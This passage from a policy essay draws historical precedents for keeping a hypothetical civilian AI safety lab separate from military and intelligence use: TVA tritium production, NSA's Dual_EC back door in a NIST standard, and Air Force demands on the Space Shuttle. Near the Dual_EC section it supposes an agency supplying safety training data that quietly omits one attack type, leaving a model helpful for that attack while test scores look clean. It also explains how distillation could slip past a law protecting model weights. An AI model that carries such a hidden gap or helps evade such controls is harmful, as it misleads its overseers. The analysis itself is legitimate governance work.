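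The reviewers wrote that successive governments had kept civilian and military nuclear work apart even where no law required it, but that the separation had "never been absolute". The government had sold steam from a plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, for generating electricity. It had also made plutonium-238 for NASA in the Savannah River reactors and sold tritium from its weapons reactors to civilian buyers.

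These examples are weaker than they look, because each involved a military plant serving civilians, while critics of the tritium plan worried about civilian plants serving the military. The closest precedent was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, selling the government electricity to enrich uranium, some of which went into weapons. Selling electricity is a much less direct contribution to weapons than making a warhead component. The reviewers acknowledged that no commercial power reactor had produced weapons material since the mid-1960s, and that no major dual-use plants were still running.

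The reviewers' other main argument was that the government owned TVA, the only utility to bid for the work. TVA's founding law gave it national security duties as well as civilian ones. The reviewers concluded that using a TVA reactor would continue an old practice of running government plants for both purposes, and would not set a precedent.

This argument gives reason to doubt that public ownership would keep a safety lab civilian. Public ownership made it easier to justify using TVA's reactors for weapons work, because using a privately owned reactor would have raised the more awkward question of whether the government should draw private industry into that work. TVA's broad mission clause also supported the case, so a safety lab whose charter mentioned national security would be open to the same argument.

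The reviewers did set conditions. The reactors would stay on the list of sites the IAEA could inspect. Government staff would handle the tritium, extraction would take place at a separate defense site, and the fuel would be American uranium that was not subject to any promise of peaceful use.

The reviewers treated the test reactor differently. Its plutonium fuel would soon have had to come from the stock that Clinton had promised would never again go into a nuclear weapon. They acknowledged that burning plutonium to make tritium is not the same as putting it in a warhead, but judged that it could look like a broken promise and would raise serious questions abroad. So they read the statute literally and the President's pledge, which was not a law, according to its evident purpose. The broad reading of the pledge required little sacrifice, however, because the test reactor could not have met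 the full demand for tritium, while the commercial option could, at the lowest price.

### Congress and the decision

In 1998 Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts tried to extend the law by amending the annual defense bill. His amendment would have banned the production of tritium for weapons in commercial reactors, and the reviewers expected it to rule out the commercial option altogether. The House passed the amendment, but the Senate did not agree to it, and the ban failed.

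In December 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson chose TVA's Watts Bar station in Tennessee, with its Sequoyah station as the backup. He said that "separating military and civilian missions is manageable". The department would buy the service at cost under the Economy Act, the same law that an intelligence agency could use to hire Livermore. Congress endorsed the choice in October 1999. A provision in the U.S. Code directs the Energy Secretary to produce new tritium at Watts Bar or Sequoyah and keeps the accelerator design as a backup.

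Hart had wanted the department to have to persuade both chambers to lift a ban. Because the Hart-Simpson ban did not mention tritium, opponents of tritium production instead had to persuade both chambers to extend it, and they won only one. A wider ban might not have changed the outcome, since Congress ordered the production a year later anyway. But the House's 1998 vote suggests that a repeal would have faced serious opposition, and the accelerator would have looked more attractive during the debate.

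### Production from 2003 to 2026

The regulator licensed Watts Bar in September 2002 to hold up to 2,304 tritium rods at a time, and licensed both Sequoyah reactors to produce tritium a few days later. Watts Bar started its first production run in October 2003 with 240 rods. Tritium leaked through the rod walls into the cooling water faster than the designers had predicted, so for years TVA loaded far fewer rods than planned. NNSA eventually paid for a 500,000-gallon tank to help manage the contaminated water.

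Tritium production grew slowly at first, then faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was loading 704 rods per run by 2014 and 1,792 by 2020, the year its second Watts Bar reactor joined the program. NNSA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2023) dropped Sequoyah, which had never made any tritium, and concentrated the work at Watts Bar. According to TVA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024), the regulator raised the limit to 2,496 rods in each reactor on April 15, 2024.

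TVA has begun to use the higher limit. *Current Status and Future Plans for US Tritium Production* (Senor, 2026) gives a schedule of 1,824 rods in the first reactor from spring 2026 and 1,920 in the second from the fall. These are the first loads above the old limit of 1,792, and together they are nearly sixteen times the size of TVA's first load. The long-term target works out at about 2.6 kilograms of tritium a year. In 1998 planners had hoped that arms reductions might cut the need to 1.5 kilograms. NNSA (2026) also announced a record 13 tritium extractions in nine months, up from the previous record of eight in a year.

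Of the five degrees of claim, this is a paid task. TVA kept its reactors and still sells their electricity. The agreement, which GAO puts at about $1.5 billion over 35 years, covers TVA's costs without giving it a profit, so TVA has no financial reason to want more of the work. A safety lab might do well to copy that term. But the customer's needs have grown, and they could conflict with those of the power business. Senor notes that the nuclear industry is moving toward 24-month runs between refuelings. NNSA's planners are studying how to fit tritium rods into those longer runs, but also whether 12-month runs would work if the government needed tritium quickly.

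### The nonproliferation objection

Critics argued that producing tritium at Watts Bar would weaken American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had long discouraged other countries from using civilian reactors for military purposes. Kucia (2002), in *Tritium Production Licenses Granted to Civilian Power Plants*, described the licenses as breaking a taboo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Civilian Nuclear Reactor to Produce Weapons Material* reported criticism that the plan would blur the line between civilian and military technology and so undermine American credibility. When the regulator moved to raise the limit in 2024, SRS Watch's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Paves Way for Increase in Production of Tritium* (2024) added that the extra tritium would let NNSA fill warheads to their maximum, far beyond what deterrence requires.

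Everet Beckner, who ran NNSA's defense programs, replied in 2002 that policy had not changed, because the tritium would maintain existing weapons and the country was making no new ones. This doesn't really address the objection, which was about where the tritium came from. Richardson's promise to leave the reactors open to international inspectors is not very reassuring either, because the IAEA doesn't monitor tritium and in 1998 was not inspecting any American commercial power station.

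The government's best answer is that the treaty lets the United States make weapons material and forbids nearly every other country to make weapons at all, so making tritium at Watts Bar doesn't permit countries without weapons to build them. Critics could plausibly respond that the treaty depends partly on goodwill and that resentment of its unequal terms is one of the strains on it, though this is hard to test.

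France, which already had nuclear weapons, is the only other country known to have announced a similar plan. In March 2024 its armed forces minister said that the civilian power station at Civaux would make tritium for French warheads, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024). France had previously used reactors belonging to its atomic energy commission. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces says the idea had been under study since the 1990s, when the United States was considering its own plan. There is little sign that Watts Bar led France to adopt the practice.

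American officials do take precedent seriously in choosing the fuel. The Energy Department will make tritium only with uranium that carries no promise to a foreign government to use it peacefully. In 2014 the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States used European technology, under a 1992 agreement that limits its products to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The agreement's detailed wording refers to special nuclear material, as Hart-Simpson does, and GAO found that a narrow reading might permit tritium. State Department officials rejected that reading because American agreements impose similar limits on other countries, and they did not want those countries to read them narrowly. The Energy Department kept its rule even after the last plant using American technology stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and in a later report GAO still describes the rule as generally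 in force.

Similar wording therefore held in one case and failed in the other, probably because the United States wanted something from the other parties in return. The comparison is limited because in 2014 the department had enough suitable uranium to last into the 2030s, so the rule had not yet become very burdensome. The department can also exchange restricted uranium for unrestricted uranium on paper, without moving any metal.

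### A statute that protects "the weights"

This example is hypothetical, and no legislature has proposed the wording. Suppose Congress funds a safety lab and, with Hart-Simpson in mind, adds one sentence: "No agency or other person may transfer or use the weights of the Laboratory's model for military purposes." A military cyber unit wants a system that can find flaws in foreign radar software. The unit's lawyers list what it could ask for.

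| What the unit obtains | What it can do with it | Does the sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Run the model on its own machines | Yes |
| A fine-tuned copy | The same, with better results on radar | Probably, although most of the numbers have changed |
| A smaller model trained on the lab's model's answers | Run a cheaper imitation | Not clearly |
| The training data | Train its own model | No |
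| The training code and records | Repeat the lab's methods without its mistakes | No |

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, is the closest match to tritium. A contractor could send the lab's model two million questions about software flaws, save the answers, and train a smaller model to reproduce them. The lab's weights would never leave the lab. The new model would have its own weights, perhaps a tenth as many, with none copied from the original. Opponents would argue that the contractor had "used" the lab's weights for a military purpose. The unit's lawyers would answer that the lab used them to answer research questions, and that the statute has no rule about what other people do with the answers.

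The data could be valuable even to a unit that never uses the model. A lab that removes dangerous text before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, may end up with a sorted collection of that text. A safety lab would also hold records of failed training runs and of tests that showed which methods made a model better at breaking into computers. With this material, its own chips and a few of the lab's former staff, the unit might build an equivalent model.

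Better wording could borrow from a 1999 agreement with Australia on laser enrichment. That agreement covers byproducts by name, along with anything produced through the use of the technology, and it rules out "any military purpose". When Clinton sent it to Congress, the accompanying message listed tritium production among the uses it prevented. A similar definition for the lab might read:

> "Protected material" means the weights of any model the Laboratory trains, and any altered copy of them; any model that another party trains substantially on the outputs of such a model; unpublished data, code and records that would help rebuild such a model; and anything else the Board adds to this list. No agency or other person may transfer or use protected material, or anything produced with it, for any military or intelligence purpose.

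This would cover every row of the table, but it would create other problems. Taken literally, it would stop the lab from warning the Air Force about a flaw in the Air Force's own software. An exception for warnings would fix that, but it would give agencies a reason to describe their requests as warnings. The word "unpublished" is there because a safety lab has to publish, but it also means a patient agency could wait for the papers. People would also argue over "to a substantial degree", since a popular model's answers spread across the internet and end up in many other models' training data.

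Who sits on the Board matters as much as the wording. The Atomic Energy Act also allowed new materials to be added to its list, but tritium never was, in part because adding it required the written consent of the President, who needed it for warheads. If the lab's Board needed the same consent, it would probably fail to add a new item just when an agency wanted that item. Congress could instead let the Board act alone and give its members fixed terms, although a later Congress could change that, as Hart told Davis it could with plutonium.

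## Civilian encryption standards and the National Security Agency

A 1987 law made the civilian agency now called NIST responsible for setting security rules for civilian government computers. It limited the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, to an advisory role. The law had no gap like the one that left tritium out of the Hart-Simpson ban. Yet in 2006 NIST published a standard containing a method that NSA had supplied and could probably break. This required no exception to the law, because NIST had accepted NSA's advice.

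A security standard is a published set of technical rules, for instance for scrambling a message so that only someone with the key can read it. NIST writes its standards for unclassified federal systems, but companies around the world build them into their products. NSA protects American communications, which gives it reason to want these standards strong, but it also reads foreign communications, which weak standards would make easier.

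### The 1984 directive and the law that reversed it

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which President Reagan issued on September 17, made the director of NSA the "National Manager" for computer security. The director could review and approve all security standards for government computers and telecommunications. The directive covered classified information as well as other sensitive government information whose loss could harm national security.

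NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, could still issue standards, but only with a steering group's approval. The national security adviser chaired the group, and the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence sat on it. The Commerce Secretary, who was responsible for the Bureau, had no seat, although Commerce had a vote on a lower committee. The privacy group EPIC later obtained an internal memo by an assistant to the NSA director. According to the extract in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, NSA had "engineered" the directive and taken the Bureau out of the role.

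Congress returned the role to the Bureau with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which made it responsible for security standards for sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The House passed the act in June 1987, the Senate in December, and Reagan signed it on January 8, 1988. Classified systems and certain defense systems stayed outside the Bureau's control.

The law required the Bureau to use NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that the Bureau judged them suitable. NSA also got at least one of the twelve ordinary seats on a new advisory board and could comment on other agencies' security plans. The Commerce Secretary would issue the standards, and the President could reject or change them. The President could not delegate that power, and had to promptly notify two committees of Congress and publish a notice when using it. So anyone who wanted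 to overrule the Bureau on national security grounds would have to persuade the President to do it publicly.

### The 1989 memorandum

In late March 1989 NSA and NIST signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the law. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) named the signatories as NSA's director, Vice Admiral W. O. Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer.

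The memorandum set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review new security techniques before the public saw them and make sure they were consistent with national security. Suppose that in 1990 NIST had designed a way to protect tax records and NSA thought it too hard to break. Under the law, NIST could have listened to NSA and gone ahead, and only the President could have stopped the standard. Under the memorandum, NSA's three members could object in private. If the group had not agreed after 60 days, either agency could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it might go on to the President through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was settled.

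In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) testified to Congress on May 4 for its audit agency, GAO, that NIST appeared to have given NSA more than the advisory role in the law. The memorandum seemed to invite the President to block a standard before the Commerce Secretary issued it, and therefore without the notice that Congress had required.

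NIST replied that the clause covered only proposals for new research, so the working group could not approve standards. Socolar answered that this still let NSA delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. Socolar also objected that the memorandum listed research for NSA but not for NIST, and that NIST had to accept NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without checking them. But the memorandum did not legally bind the Commerce Secretary, and Socolar acknowledged that NIST might still exercise firm control in practice. Two years later, NIST (1991) told federal agencies that the law and a newer, classified presidential directive had clarified who did what.

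GAO's concern came up again 25 years later in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by outside advisers issued by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In it, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that if anyone had read the clause as giving NSA a veto, the veto would have been inappropriate and possibly contrary to the law. The agencies had already replaced the memorandum in 2010. The new version keeps the joint review before publication, but the clause no longer mentions an appeal or a freeze.

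The 1989 version was still in force when NIST adopted the faulty method in 2006. None of the advisers' reports describes NSA invoking the clause over the method. A veto can also discourage people from making proposals, which would leave little trace, but the advisers found simpler explanations in this case.

### How Dual_EC could give away its own secrets

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't guess. A computer gathers a little true randomness from physical sources, then stretches it with a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret internal number called its state, and anyone who learns the state can compute all of the generator's later output.

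When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the protocol requires the server to send some of its random numbers unencrypted. The server uses others to make the secret key, so the public numbers must reveal nothing about the random number generator's internal state.

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC for short, was one of four generators in the 2006 standard. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a type of curve called an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, and a computer can do this quickly. Working backward from the result to the number is so slow that nobody can do it at the sizes the standard uses. If s₁ is the current state and x( ) means "take the horizontal coordinate", then:

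- the output is r₁ = x(s₁Q)
- the next state is s₂ = x(s₁P)

P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Calculating d from the two points is the same impossibly slow problem. But someone who created one point by multiplying the other would know d from the start. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain what that person could do:

1. Read r₁ from the public part of a connection. The generator drops the top 16 bits of each output, so the attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for them.
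2. For each possibility, find the point on the curve with that horizontal coordinate. One of these points is s₁Q.
3. Multiply it by d. Since d × s₁Q = s₁ × dQ, the result is s₁P.
4. Take the horizontal coordinate of s₁P, which is the next state, s₂. Further output shows which of the possibilities was right.

The trick is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and d be 7, so that P is 35. If the state is 4, the generator outputs 4 × 5 = 20 and moves to the state 4 × 35 = 140. An eavesdropper who knows d multiplies 20 by 7 and gets 140. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 20 by 5 to find the old state. Nobody can do the equivalent division on the curve, so only someone who knows d can predict the next output.

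Bernstein and other researchers tested the attack on real software in 2014. They did not know d for the standard's own points, so they replaced them with points whose d they knew. With a cluster of 16 processors, they broke a connection in under three seconds when the server used one version of BSAFE, a software library from the security company RSA. Breaking a connection with another version took about an hour.

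### The warnings before and after 2006

Dual_EC came from NSA and entered NIST's standard through X9, a committee that writes standards for the banking industry. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the project, notes in his slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the public could not see X9's documents and that NIST and NSA employees did most of the work. In 2003 the American delegation to ISO, the international standards body, objected to ISO's whole draft on random numbers and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. According to Bernstein and colleagues, ISO adopted Dual_EC in 2005.

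In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key opens the back door. Another way of generating Q would have made the private key much harder to know, but Johnson wrote that NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and had not allowed public discussion of it. Kelsey said in 2014 that the significance of this had not been clear at the time.

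In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door to the X9 committee. NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing equipment that used them to qualify for NIST certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points but recommended against doing so. It certified only implementations that used the original points, so engineers who wanted to avoid them had to give up certification or choose another generator.

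In early 2006, academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual_EC's output was also slightly biased. The bias should have been enough to disqualify it, as Felten told NIST's advisory committee. The obvious repair was to discard more bits of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical. NSA maintained that the repair was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

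Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, gave the public warning in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they replaced Q with a point of their own for which they knew the secret number. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had the secret number for the original Q. They recommended discarding more bits or using a fresh random Q each time.

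That November, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness could "only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the method. More than 50 products that passed NIST's certification included Dual_EC, and some versions of BSAFE used it by default, although most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it once the weakness was public.

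### The 2013 reports

On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described an NSA program to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw that the Microsoft researchers found. According to *Scientific American*, NIST denied the accusations and said it would never deliberately weaken a standard.

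By September 10 NIST had published a bulletin strongly recommending that people stop using Dual_EC. It issued a draft standard without the method on April 21, 2014, and the final version on June 24, 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, nine years after the method entered the standard.

The public evidence against NSA is strong but circumstantial. Nobody outside the agency has shown that NSA knows d. Richard George, a former technical director of NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation at a conference in May 2014. He said NSA wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He added that other users were free to pick their own points.

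Two facts in Bernstein and colleagues' account fit poorly with that explanation. In practice, NIST's certification rules did not leave users free to pick their own points. In December 2013, Reuters also reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. NSA would have had little reason to pay for that if it expected no one else to use the generator. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from NSA on the payment.

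### What the advisers found about NIST's dependence

NIST's director asked the agency's standing committee of outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and in April 2014 the committee assembled seven experts. Federal rules on advisory groups prevented the seven from writing a joint report, so each wrote their own. The committee adopted its own recommendations in July.

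Felten thought a deliberate back door "highly likely", and Ron Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt by either agency in the history NIST presented. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but thought there was too little information to tell whether it was complicit. The panel relied mainly on NIST's account because lawyers were still clearing the original emails for release. NSA was reviewing the emails between the two agencies and sent nobody to the panel's main meeting.

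The experts largely agreed about how the mistake happened. NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on staff. Its few cryptographers concentrated on the other generators in the standard, which they understood better, and left Dual_EC to NSA. NIST blamed a small and closed standards group, poor record-keeping that let serious concerns come up repeatedly without a proper answer, and its own misplaced trust in NSA. It kept Dual_EC partly because the Defense Department was already using it.

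One NIST employee told the panel that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question without knowing NSA's intentions. It could also have generated new points in a public ceremony, which Felten thought would have been easy.

The committee concluded that NIST could keep seeking NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It urged NIST to hire more experts and bring in academics. Rivest suggested expanding the existing handful of cryptographers to a team of about 40 and putting all communications with NSA about standards in writing and on the public record.

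Kelsey (2015) acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the method. NIST told the panel that it had hired an elliptic curve expert and now required every standard to acknowledge NSA's contributions, which earlier standards had not always done. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its investments and processes after hearing from the committee and the public. These changes make it easier to see where a standard came from. They would do less to help NIST judge unfamiliar mathematics from NSA in the future, because that depends on whether NIST can keep enough specialists.

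### When NSA's help made standards stronger

NIST had reason to trust NSA, which had improved its standards before. In the mid-1970s the Bureau adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard. The final version had unexplained changes to its internal tables, and critics suspected that NSA had weakened them. Long afterward, academic researchers discovered an attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that the new tables protected against it. NSA also suggested a change that strengthened an early version of the Secure Hash Algorithm, which produces short fingerprints of files. Rivest notes that NSA never published its reasons.

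NSA's record on the Data Encryption Standard was mixed because it also pressed for a shorter key. Lipner points out that this made the standard easier to build into the chips of the day. Felten knew of no technical justification for the shorter key and thought it might be an early sign of NSA's mixed motives.

If the Bureau had refused every unexplained change, it would have rejected the better tables along with the shorter key. That is a good reason to listen to NSA, and nearly all the panel's cryptographers accepted that its expertise was valuable. But the Bureau could not tell a helpful secret change from a harmful one, so the case for deferring to NSA is weaker.

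Open competitions offer a way around the problem. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced the Data Encryption Standard, through an international contest in which outside cryptographers could attack every entry. Rivest called AES perhaps the jewel among NIST's standards. But competitions are expensive, as Preneel noted, and they need a large community of outside experts.

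### Influence without a transfer

NIST had the legal authority to refuse Dual_EC. In 2002 Congress wrote the agency's responsibility for unclassified systems into the Federal Information Security Management Act. NIST notes that the act also directs it to consult agencies such as NSA. The decision, however, remained with NIST.

The government had less success when it asked openly for access to encrypted messages. In the early 1990s NSA and the FBI promoted "escrowed encryption", in which two government agencies would each hold half of a master key and release it for court-ordered wiretaps. NIST standardized the scheme and agreed to hold one of the halves. Companies and some members of Congress opposed it, and it was abandoned within about a decade. Dual_EC was harder to oppose, because for years its critics could show only that a backdoor was possible.

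NSA put something into NIST's work rather than taking anything from it, so none of the five degrees of claim describes what happened here. A safety lab could face the same thing. Suppose the lab wants its model to refuse to help people attack power stations, and NSA offers ten thousand secret examples of such attacks for training and testing. If NSA left out one type of flaw that it used itself, the model might go on helping with that type while the lab's test scores looked excellent. A statute protecting the weights would not apply to this.

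The lab could ask whether the material might hide a gap, as NIST should have done, and commission separate tests from people with no connection to NSA. This would probably be harder for the lab than it would have been for NIST, which could easily have replaced the two points on the curve. The lab would find it hard even to check ten thousand examples from a secret source for omissions.

NSA also has a role in testing AI models, alongside NIST's CAISI. When CAISI tests a model's ability to attack ordinary software, it can get a second opinion from universities and security companies. It has far fewer outside experts to consult when a test depends on classified knowledge, such as how to design a warhead.

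## The Space Shuttle and space station: military claims on civilian spacecraft

The 1958 law that created NASA, the American civilian space agency, divided space work between NASA and the Pentagon. The President would settle any dispute over which agency was responsible, whereas NIST could in principle reject NSA's advice on encryption. Over the next thirty years, Air Force requirements changed the wings and cargo bay of NASA's Space Shuttle, and the Pentagon demanded a right to work on NASA's space station.

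### The Space Act's division of work

The U.S. Code (2009) puts a civilian agency in charge of American space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons development, military operations or national defense. The Defense Department is responsible for those activities and the research they need. The President decides doubtful cases. The U.S. Code (2023) still contains this rule.

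The rule assigns responsibility for activities, but it does not forbid NASA to help the military or the military to use what NASA builds. The Pentagon is responsible for a spy satellite, for example, but NASA can sell the Air Force the launch that carries it into orbit. The president, who is also commander in chief, settles any dispute over responsibility.

NASA therefore did a good deal of secret work from the start, as *NASA's Secret Relationships* (David, 2015) shows from declassified documents. It kept up the cover story that the U-2 spy plane studied the weather, which embarrassed the agency when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. From 1963 its engineers tested models of Soviet aircraft and missiles in wind tunnels for the CIA. NASA also benefited, since the camera on its Lunar Orbiters, which photographed landing sites for the Apollo missions, came from a canceled spy satellite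 program.

The intelligence agencies also wanted a say in what NASA published. A 1965 agreement barred NASA's cameras in orbit from resolving anything smaller than about 20 meters on the ground. Until 1975, intelligence officials reviewed astronauts' photographs of the Earth before release. A safety lab could expect similar requests, since a paper on how to remove a model's refusals or detect a hidden flaw might reveal a method that an agency used itself.

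NASA did not always agree to military requests. In 1975 the Pentagon asked it to encrypt data from GEOS-3, a satellite that measured the height of the sea, because the data could help Soviet submarines aim their missiles. NASA refused but agreed to restrict data from waters where those submarines operated. The Pentagon made the same demand about a later satellite, and the dispute went to President Carter, who in May 1977 ordered the open release of data from both. By then the Pentagon's new civilian leaders had concluded that the data would not help the Soviet Union, so Carter did not have to overrule them.

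### What the Air Force wanted from the Shuttle

In 1969 NASA wanted a space station, a mission to Mars and a reusable vehicle to carry people and cargo to orbit. Congress and the White House had little enthusiasm for the station or the Mars mission. The reusable vehicle, which became the Space Shuttle, looked easier to justify if it also launched military satellites.

The Air Force didn't need the Shuttle. Its Titan III rockets worked well, and Grant Hansen, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, said in 1970, "We don't consider the Shuttle important enough to set money aside for it." *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) describes meetings at the Georgetown home of George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight. Michael Yarymovych, another Air Force official, recalled telling Mueller that the service would support the Shuttle only if it had a big cargo bay and could glide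 far to either side of its path, and Mueller agreed.

| Feature | What NASA wanted for itself | What the Air Force required |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways glide on return | 250–400 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles |
| Length of cargo bay | Less than 60 feet | 60 feet |
| Width of cargo bay | 15 feet, for station modules | 15 feet |
| Cargo | 25,000 pounds to a space station | 40,000 pounds to an orbit over the poles |

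The first requirement came from a plan to photograph a crisis and land with the film after one orbit. In 1968, American satellites had photographed Soviet troops massing near Czechoslovakia, but the pictures came back too late to warn anyone. To pass over the Soviet far north, the Shuttle would take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California into a polar orbit. During an orbit of about 90 minutes, the Earth turns 22.5 degrees, or 1,350 nautical miles at the equator. At Vandenberg's latitude, about 35 degrees north, the distance is 1,350 × cos 35°, or roughly 1,100 nautical miles, so the runway would be that far east of the Shuttle's path when it returned.

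Maxime Faget, NASA's leading spacecraft designer, had proposed a Shuttle with short, straight wings. It would fall through the upper atmosphere nose high and belly first, to keep the heating brief, and would fly like an airplane only just before landing. That design could glide about 230 nautical miles sideways. Reaching 1,100 required a triangular delta wing and a much longer glide at very high speed. The vehicle would absorb more heat over a bigger surface, so it needed more insulation, which made it heavier and more expensive.

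The Air Force's demands were one of several reasons for the delta wing. Alfred Draper, an engineer at one of the service's laboratories, argued that Faget's design would stall and then dive to pick up speed, which pilots regard as a prelude to a crash. He thought any sensible fix would lead to a delta. NASA also worried that a straight-winged Shuttle would come down in the ocean after a failed launch from Vandenberg. But that risk mattered mainly because the Air Force wanted polar launches, and Faget kept producing straight-wing designs until 1971, when a superior stopped the work.

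NASA had its own use for the bay's width but did not need its full length, which suited long reconnaissance satellites. Late in 1970 Faget suggested cutting the width from 15 feet to 12, arguing that NASA did not need the full width either. An Air Force major rejected the idea within three days. When NASA considered a bay of 12 by 40 feet, Hansen replied in June 1971 that between 71 of 149 and 129 of 232 planned military payloads, depending on the forecast, would still need Titan rockets.

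NASA accepted the Air Force's whole list of requirements at a meeting in Williamsburg, Virginia, in January 1971. The Air Force would pay for its own launch site but not for developing or building the vehicles. Heppenheimer compares the deal to a treaty between a superpower and a banana republic.

NASA got political support in return. In March 1971 the Air Force Secretary told the Senate that if studies confirmed the Shuttle's promise, the service would strongly recommend building it and would expect to launch nearly all its satellites on it. President Nixon approved the full-sized version in January 1972. When budget officials proposed cutting the program in 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that the country should build both launch sites and five Shuttles, or cancel the program. Carter kept both sites and four Shuttles. In 1980 Brown persuaded him to move another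 $1 billion from the Air Force's budget to the Shuttle.

### Ten military missions

The Pentagon had expected to fly about 20 Shuttle missions a year from 1978 to 1990. In all, it flew ten of the Shuttle's 135 flights. The first took off on January 24, 1985, and released a classified satellite, according to NASA's *40 Years Ago*. David counts two dedicated military missions before the Challenger accident of January 1986 and eight between 1988 and 1992. NASA's *Space Shuttle Projects* is consistent with that count, since it lists the August 1989 flight as the fourth. David calls all eight later missions classified, but AmericaSpace's *Into the Black* (2012) points out that the cargo of the November 1991 mission, a missile-warning satellite, was public knowledge months before the flight.

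The military began to leave the Shuttle before the Challenger accident. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, three years late, and none of the vehicles could lift the promised weight. For launches from Vandenberg they fell about 8,000 pounds short, so the Shuttle could not carry any reconnaissance satellite from there. In 1983 the Pentagon asked for new rockets of its own. NASA fought the request, arguing that the Pentagon was abandoning the Shuttle. In February 1985 President Reagan approved ten rockets, later named Titan IV, that could carry payloads of the size and weight the Shuttle was designed for.

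Challenger broke apart eleven months later, killing its crew of seven, and no Shuttle flew again until September 1988. The accident left military satellites waiting on the ground because the Air Force had few other rockets left and manufacturers had closed the production lines. NASA also canceled several improvements as unsafe, which doubled the shortfall at Vandenberg to 16,000 pounds. The Air Force mothballed its launch site there without ever using it for a Shuttle flight. In December 1986 Reagan ordered the government to stop relying on the Shuttle alone, and after 1992 the Pentagon launched all its satellites on ordinary rockets.

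Intelligence officials had already worried about relying on astronauts for reconnaissance. In 1969 Nixon canceled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, an Air Force project to put astronauts in orbit with a spy telescope. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had not supported the project. His advisers feared that one astronaut's death could ground the program for a long time and cripple reconnaissance. The government then planned to move nearly all its satellites, including reconnaissance satellites, to the Shuttle, which carried the same risk.

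### The Pentagon's late demand on the space station

Reagan announced the space station in January 1984 and invited American allies to join. NASA had asked the Pentagon about its needs while planning the project. In a letter to a British minister dated April 6, 1984, and printed in NASA's *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, NASA head James Beggs wrote that the Defense Department had concluded it had "no requirements" for a crewed station. The station would be civil and funded entirely from NASA's budget.

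Although Beggs had ruled out military funding and military requirements, the same letter allowed any national security users to pay to use the station, as they could the Shuttle, provided that their work was "peaceful" and "non-aggressive".

Canada, Japan and the European Space Agency's members accepted the invitation in principle in 1985. In late 1986 the United States changed its position and insisted on a right to use the station for national security. Kevin Spradling, an Air Force officer who studied the negotiations at McGill University, writes in *Military Use of the International Space Station* that this demand nearly ended them. Many people suspected that the Pentagon wanted the station for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles, partly from space. A Pentagon official gave a broader reason in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. May Use Space Station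 for 'Star Wars'*, saying that the station would last thirty years or more and that defense or intelligence agencies might well find a use for it in that time.

The Air Force's demands on the Shuttle came from specific needs, such as the length of its satellites. The Pentagon had no particular use in mind for the station, but wanted to make sure that nobody could refuse it one later. A safety lab may find this second kind of request hard to oppose, because there is no specific use to object to.

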